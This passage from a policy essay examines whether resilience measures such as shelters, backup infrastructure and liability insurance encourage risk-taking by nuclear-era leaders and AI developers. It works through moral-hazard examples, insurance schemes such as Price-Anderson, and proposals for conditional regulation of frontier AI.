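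The last difference is more favorable to prevention. A leader practicing brinkmanship has no use for a perfectly safe confrontation, but nobody needs AI to be dangerous in order to profit from it. A government that could make AI safe at low cost would keep nearly all of its benefits, so unlike a leader in a nuclear crisis, it has this reason to pay for prevention. But those benefits continue from year to year, even without a rival, so the temptation to accept some danger does not end as a crisis does.

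Countries also come to depend on AI for basic services such as water supply, which never relied on nuclear weapons. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human workers in critical services, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. Emergency stocks would not prevent the outcome Sienicki and Sienicki warn about, in which people could permanently lose meaningful control over the future through gradual delegation, without any sudden disaster and perhaps while remaining prosperous.

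Growing dependence would also make a shutdown more expensive. If it raised the cost in the earlier example from 20 units to 40, an official without stockpiles would wait until the chance of disaster was above 40 percent. Jackson recommends that infrastructure companies keep manual or older methods available, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. These backups would help in an accident and make it easier for officials to turn the AI off before one happened.

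## Can a survival plan be designed to discourage risk-taking?

Insurers have long looked for ways to protect people without encouraging them to take risks, because insurers lose money if customers become careless once covered. To limit this moral hazard, they make customers pay part of any loss, charge more for greater risk, and monitor what customers do.

Suppose a firm can work safely, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs 100 units, or take a shortcut that earns 1 unit more but raises the chance to 5 percent. The shortcut adds 4 units to the expected loss, so a firm without insurance refuses it. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed price, the shortcut adds nothing to the firm's own expected loss, and the firm takes it. But if the firm has to pay the first 30 units of any loss itself, the shortcut costs it 1.2 units on average, which is more than it earns, so the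 firm works safely. In this example, the firm avoids the shortcut as long as it bears more than a quarter of the loss.

The insurer could also cover everything and charge 4 units more to any firm that takes the shortcut. It would have to send inspectors to find out which firms do.

These tools have equivalents in planning for a catastrophe. Leaders keep part of the loss if the plan protects the public but not them. A government can charge AI developers for risk by making them pay for generators and vaccine stocks, with the most dangerous developers paying the most. It can also monitor them by testing their models. A president in a nuclear crisis is harder to restrain, because nobody can charge him for the risk he takes or monitor his decisions as he makes them.

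Taxpayers fund most survival planning, so a careless developer pays no more for it than a careful one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds where contributions also don't depend on how careful the contributor is. The American oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation, and the same is probably true of a public resilience program.

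### When insurers reduce risk

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the article covers insurers' failures as well as their successes. It argues that insurance reduces accidents if the insurer's prevention efforts more than make up for the customer's weaker reason to be careful. This is most likely where firms already take too little care, as they often do with rare disasters. Studies of pollution fit the argument. Insurance against frequent, small releases sometimes seems to make firms more careless, while insurance against large ones, such as oil spills, seems to make them safer.

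The best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. In 1981, researchers calculated from insurers' prices that the insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

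Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers can also save money by helping a customer hide evidence of negligence, which doesn't prevent any harm. Trout therefore favors strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if no one can prove it was careless.

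Trout proposes that governments require the few developers of the most powerful AI models to buy at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use an insurer it owned, since that insurer would have little reason to restrain its parent. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist expect a mutual to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

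Insurance could make each use of AI safer and still increase the total danger if it led companies to use AI much more. If insurance halved the chance of disaster in each use but tripled the number of uses, the overall risk would rise by about half. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors, and it presents insurance as a way to give these leaders confidence. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants insurance to speed up adoption.

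### What two American schemes did

The US government has backed private insurers against nuclear accidents and terrorism. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Trout and colleagues report that ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Because each company helps pay for the others' accidents, it has a reason to care how they run their plants. But the act also limits what the industry can owe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that liability for radiation damage is capped at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Once an accident reaches that cap, further harm doesn't increase the damages the companies pay.

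The terrorism program, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, leaves private companies with less reason to prevent losses. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. In the earlier article, Trout notes that the government has charged nearly flat rates for its help in both schemes, and that the terrorism program collects its money only after an attack. Both schemes brought private insurers back into markets they had avoided, so a government that wants companies to cover more of the loss may first have to promise to cover part of it.

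### When the loss is larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the firm in the first example has assets of only 20 units. If an accident costs 100, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims bear the other 80. The shortcut adds only 0.8 units to the firm's expected loss, so it takes the shortcut even without insurance. Making the firm responsible for the first 30 units would not help, because it has only 20.

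Compulsory insurance can solve this problem by charging the firm in advance. If the insurer sees the shortcut and adds 4 units to the price, the firm again rejects the shortcut. But insurers have limits too, and if the largest policy available pays 50 units, the shortcut adds only 2 units to the price. A firm that could earn 3 units from the shortcut would then take it.

Trout puts the most any company can insure at about $20 billion. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, or about 500 times as much. Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

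*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes that the government charge developers a fee for the risks that private insurers cannot cover, and return the money to the industry for safety research. Such a fee could discourage dangerous work even when the risk is extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that suggest a company was also risking a much larger one.

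Either way, someone has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes a similar exercise for AI. Most developers now pay nothing for their worst risks, so a rough price would be an improvement. But Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation. Insurance also could not restrain a company willing to pay any price to win a race.

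### Fisher's knife

In a 1981 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested putting the code for launching nuclear weapons in a capsule inside a volunteer's chest. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

Fisher thought that official language made nuclear war too easy to order. In the passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted, he imagines a president approving a war plan by its code name, in jargon that makes the deaths feel remote. Killing the volunteer would force the president to confront one person's death before ordering an attack that would kill millions, though it would not change how many people died in the war.

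The idea would also work well alongside shelters, because the president would still have to kill the young man however many lives the shelters were expected to save.

siawyoung's *roger fisher on proxy murder* quotes the reply that Fisher got from friends in the Pentagon, who said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that "He might never push the button." Fisher could reasonably have answered that a president unable to kill one person should not be killing tens of millions. But his friends had a point about deterrence. If Soviet leaders believed that the president could not bring himself to do it, they would have less reason to fear retaliation, and an attack might become more likely.

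A milder version could require the killing only if the United States meant to strike first. This would leave the threat of retaliation intact, but it would weaken the American threat to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. It would also do little to discourage brinkmanship, which a president can practice without needing the code.

### Shelters for leaders or for the public

A less gruesome way to keep a leader cautious is to protect everyone except him. Suppose that 40 of the 190 units of loss in the earlier crisis model are the leader's own, including his life and his family, and that the other 150 are the deaths of citizens he cares about. A bunker removes his own 40 units, and public shelters halve the 150. Disaster also does 100 units of harm abroad, which he ignores. If he goes to his limit, the results are:

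| Who has shelter | Largest risk the leader accepts | Expected loss to the public | Expected harm abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5% | 7.5 | 5 |
| Only the leader | 6.3% | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Only the public | 8% | 6 | 8 |
| Both | 11.8% | 8.8 | 11.8 |

Citizens do best when they have shelters and the leader does not. The leader's own exposure works like the 30 units that the insured firm had to pay. If he then gets a bunker too, the citizens end up worse off than if nobody had any protection. This design does not protect people abroad, who lose in every case.

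A country could shelter the president's successors but not the president who decided to risk an attack, and the government could still keep working afterward. Few presidents would agree to this, although Eisenhower expected little from his own bunker.

### Making protection conditional

The crisis model gave its best result when shelters worked but did not lead the leader to take more risk. A rule might achieve this without deceiving anyone. A regulator could cap the chance of disaster it would allow from a new AI model, and refuse to raise the cap just because hospitals had bought generators. Developers would earn permission for riskier work by improving their own safeguards, and the public would keep the full benefit of the generators. The rule would also stop a developer from justifying an incautious release by arguing that one rich country could cope well.

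The rule would sometimes forbid a risk that better protection has made worth taking. A country with good defenses against disease might want its scientists to use an AI model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. The regulator could allow exceptions if it also counted the expected harm to other countries, but companies could then lobby for each exception.

A legislature could instead refuse to pay for protection until companies met some standard of prevention. That is a worse design, because if the companies failed, the public would go without generators. It would be better to withhold something the companies want. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could promise to cover losses beyond what private insurance pays, and in return demand security measures, transparency and payments from developers. But people expect the government to help after a disaster whether or not it promised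 to, so a company that refused the conditions might still count on a rescue.

To enforce any of these conditions, a regulator would need access to a company's unreleased models, the legal power to stop training or release, and enough independence to use that power against a company the government wanted to win. Voluntary promises are weaker because a company that keeps them may fall behind one that does not. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and also asked for mandatory checks on AI. The delay did not depend on how well society was prepared.

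A president has no regulator to hold him to a 5 percent risk during a crisis. Congress can refuse to pay for shelters, and treaty inspectors can count them, but neither can enforce such a limit.

No government or AI company is known to have adopted a rule that stops new protection from justifying riskier AI development. The closest example may be American flood insurance, which the federal government offers only in communities that adopt rules for building on flood plains, but the government has struggled to charge premiums that reflect the risk. A similar program for AI would have to define what it covers, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

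### Leaving people unprotected

The opposite remedy is to build no protection, so that leaders stay afraid. It is cheap and needs no regulator, but it could lead to a great many deaths. If evacuation would have cut deaths by two-thirds, as FEMA optimistically forecast, giving up the plan would save lives on average only if it cut the chance of war by more than two-thirds. In a purely accidental war, the lack of protection would only add deaths.

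Even if leaving people unprotected reduced the expected number of deaths, a government that did so on purpose would be holding them hostage to restrain itself. Most of them would have no say in a crisis, and many are children. Similarly, few people would accept a city closing its burns unit to make residents more careful with matches, even if it led to fewer fires. Fisher's plan, by contrast, would have required the president to kill one person to get access to the weapons, and that person would have volunteered.

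Waskow answered that nuclear weapons had already made everyone a hostage. That is true, but a government that cannot protect people from a danger differs from one that could and chooses not to. A better defense is that citizens might agree to go without shelters if they were convinced this made them less likely to die. Their government would have to ask them, and they would need good evidence about how their leaders would respond.

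The case for deliberate vulnerability is weaker still for AI. Vulnerability can discourage risk-taking only if the person taking the risk cares what happens to the people left exposed, or at least suffers when they do. A president will probably care if his cities are destroyed, but an AI company may bear only a small part of the harm from a blackout. Removing backup generators from hospitals would give the company little extra reason to be careful, and patients would die in the next power cut, whatever its cause.
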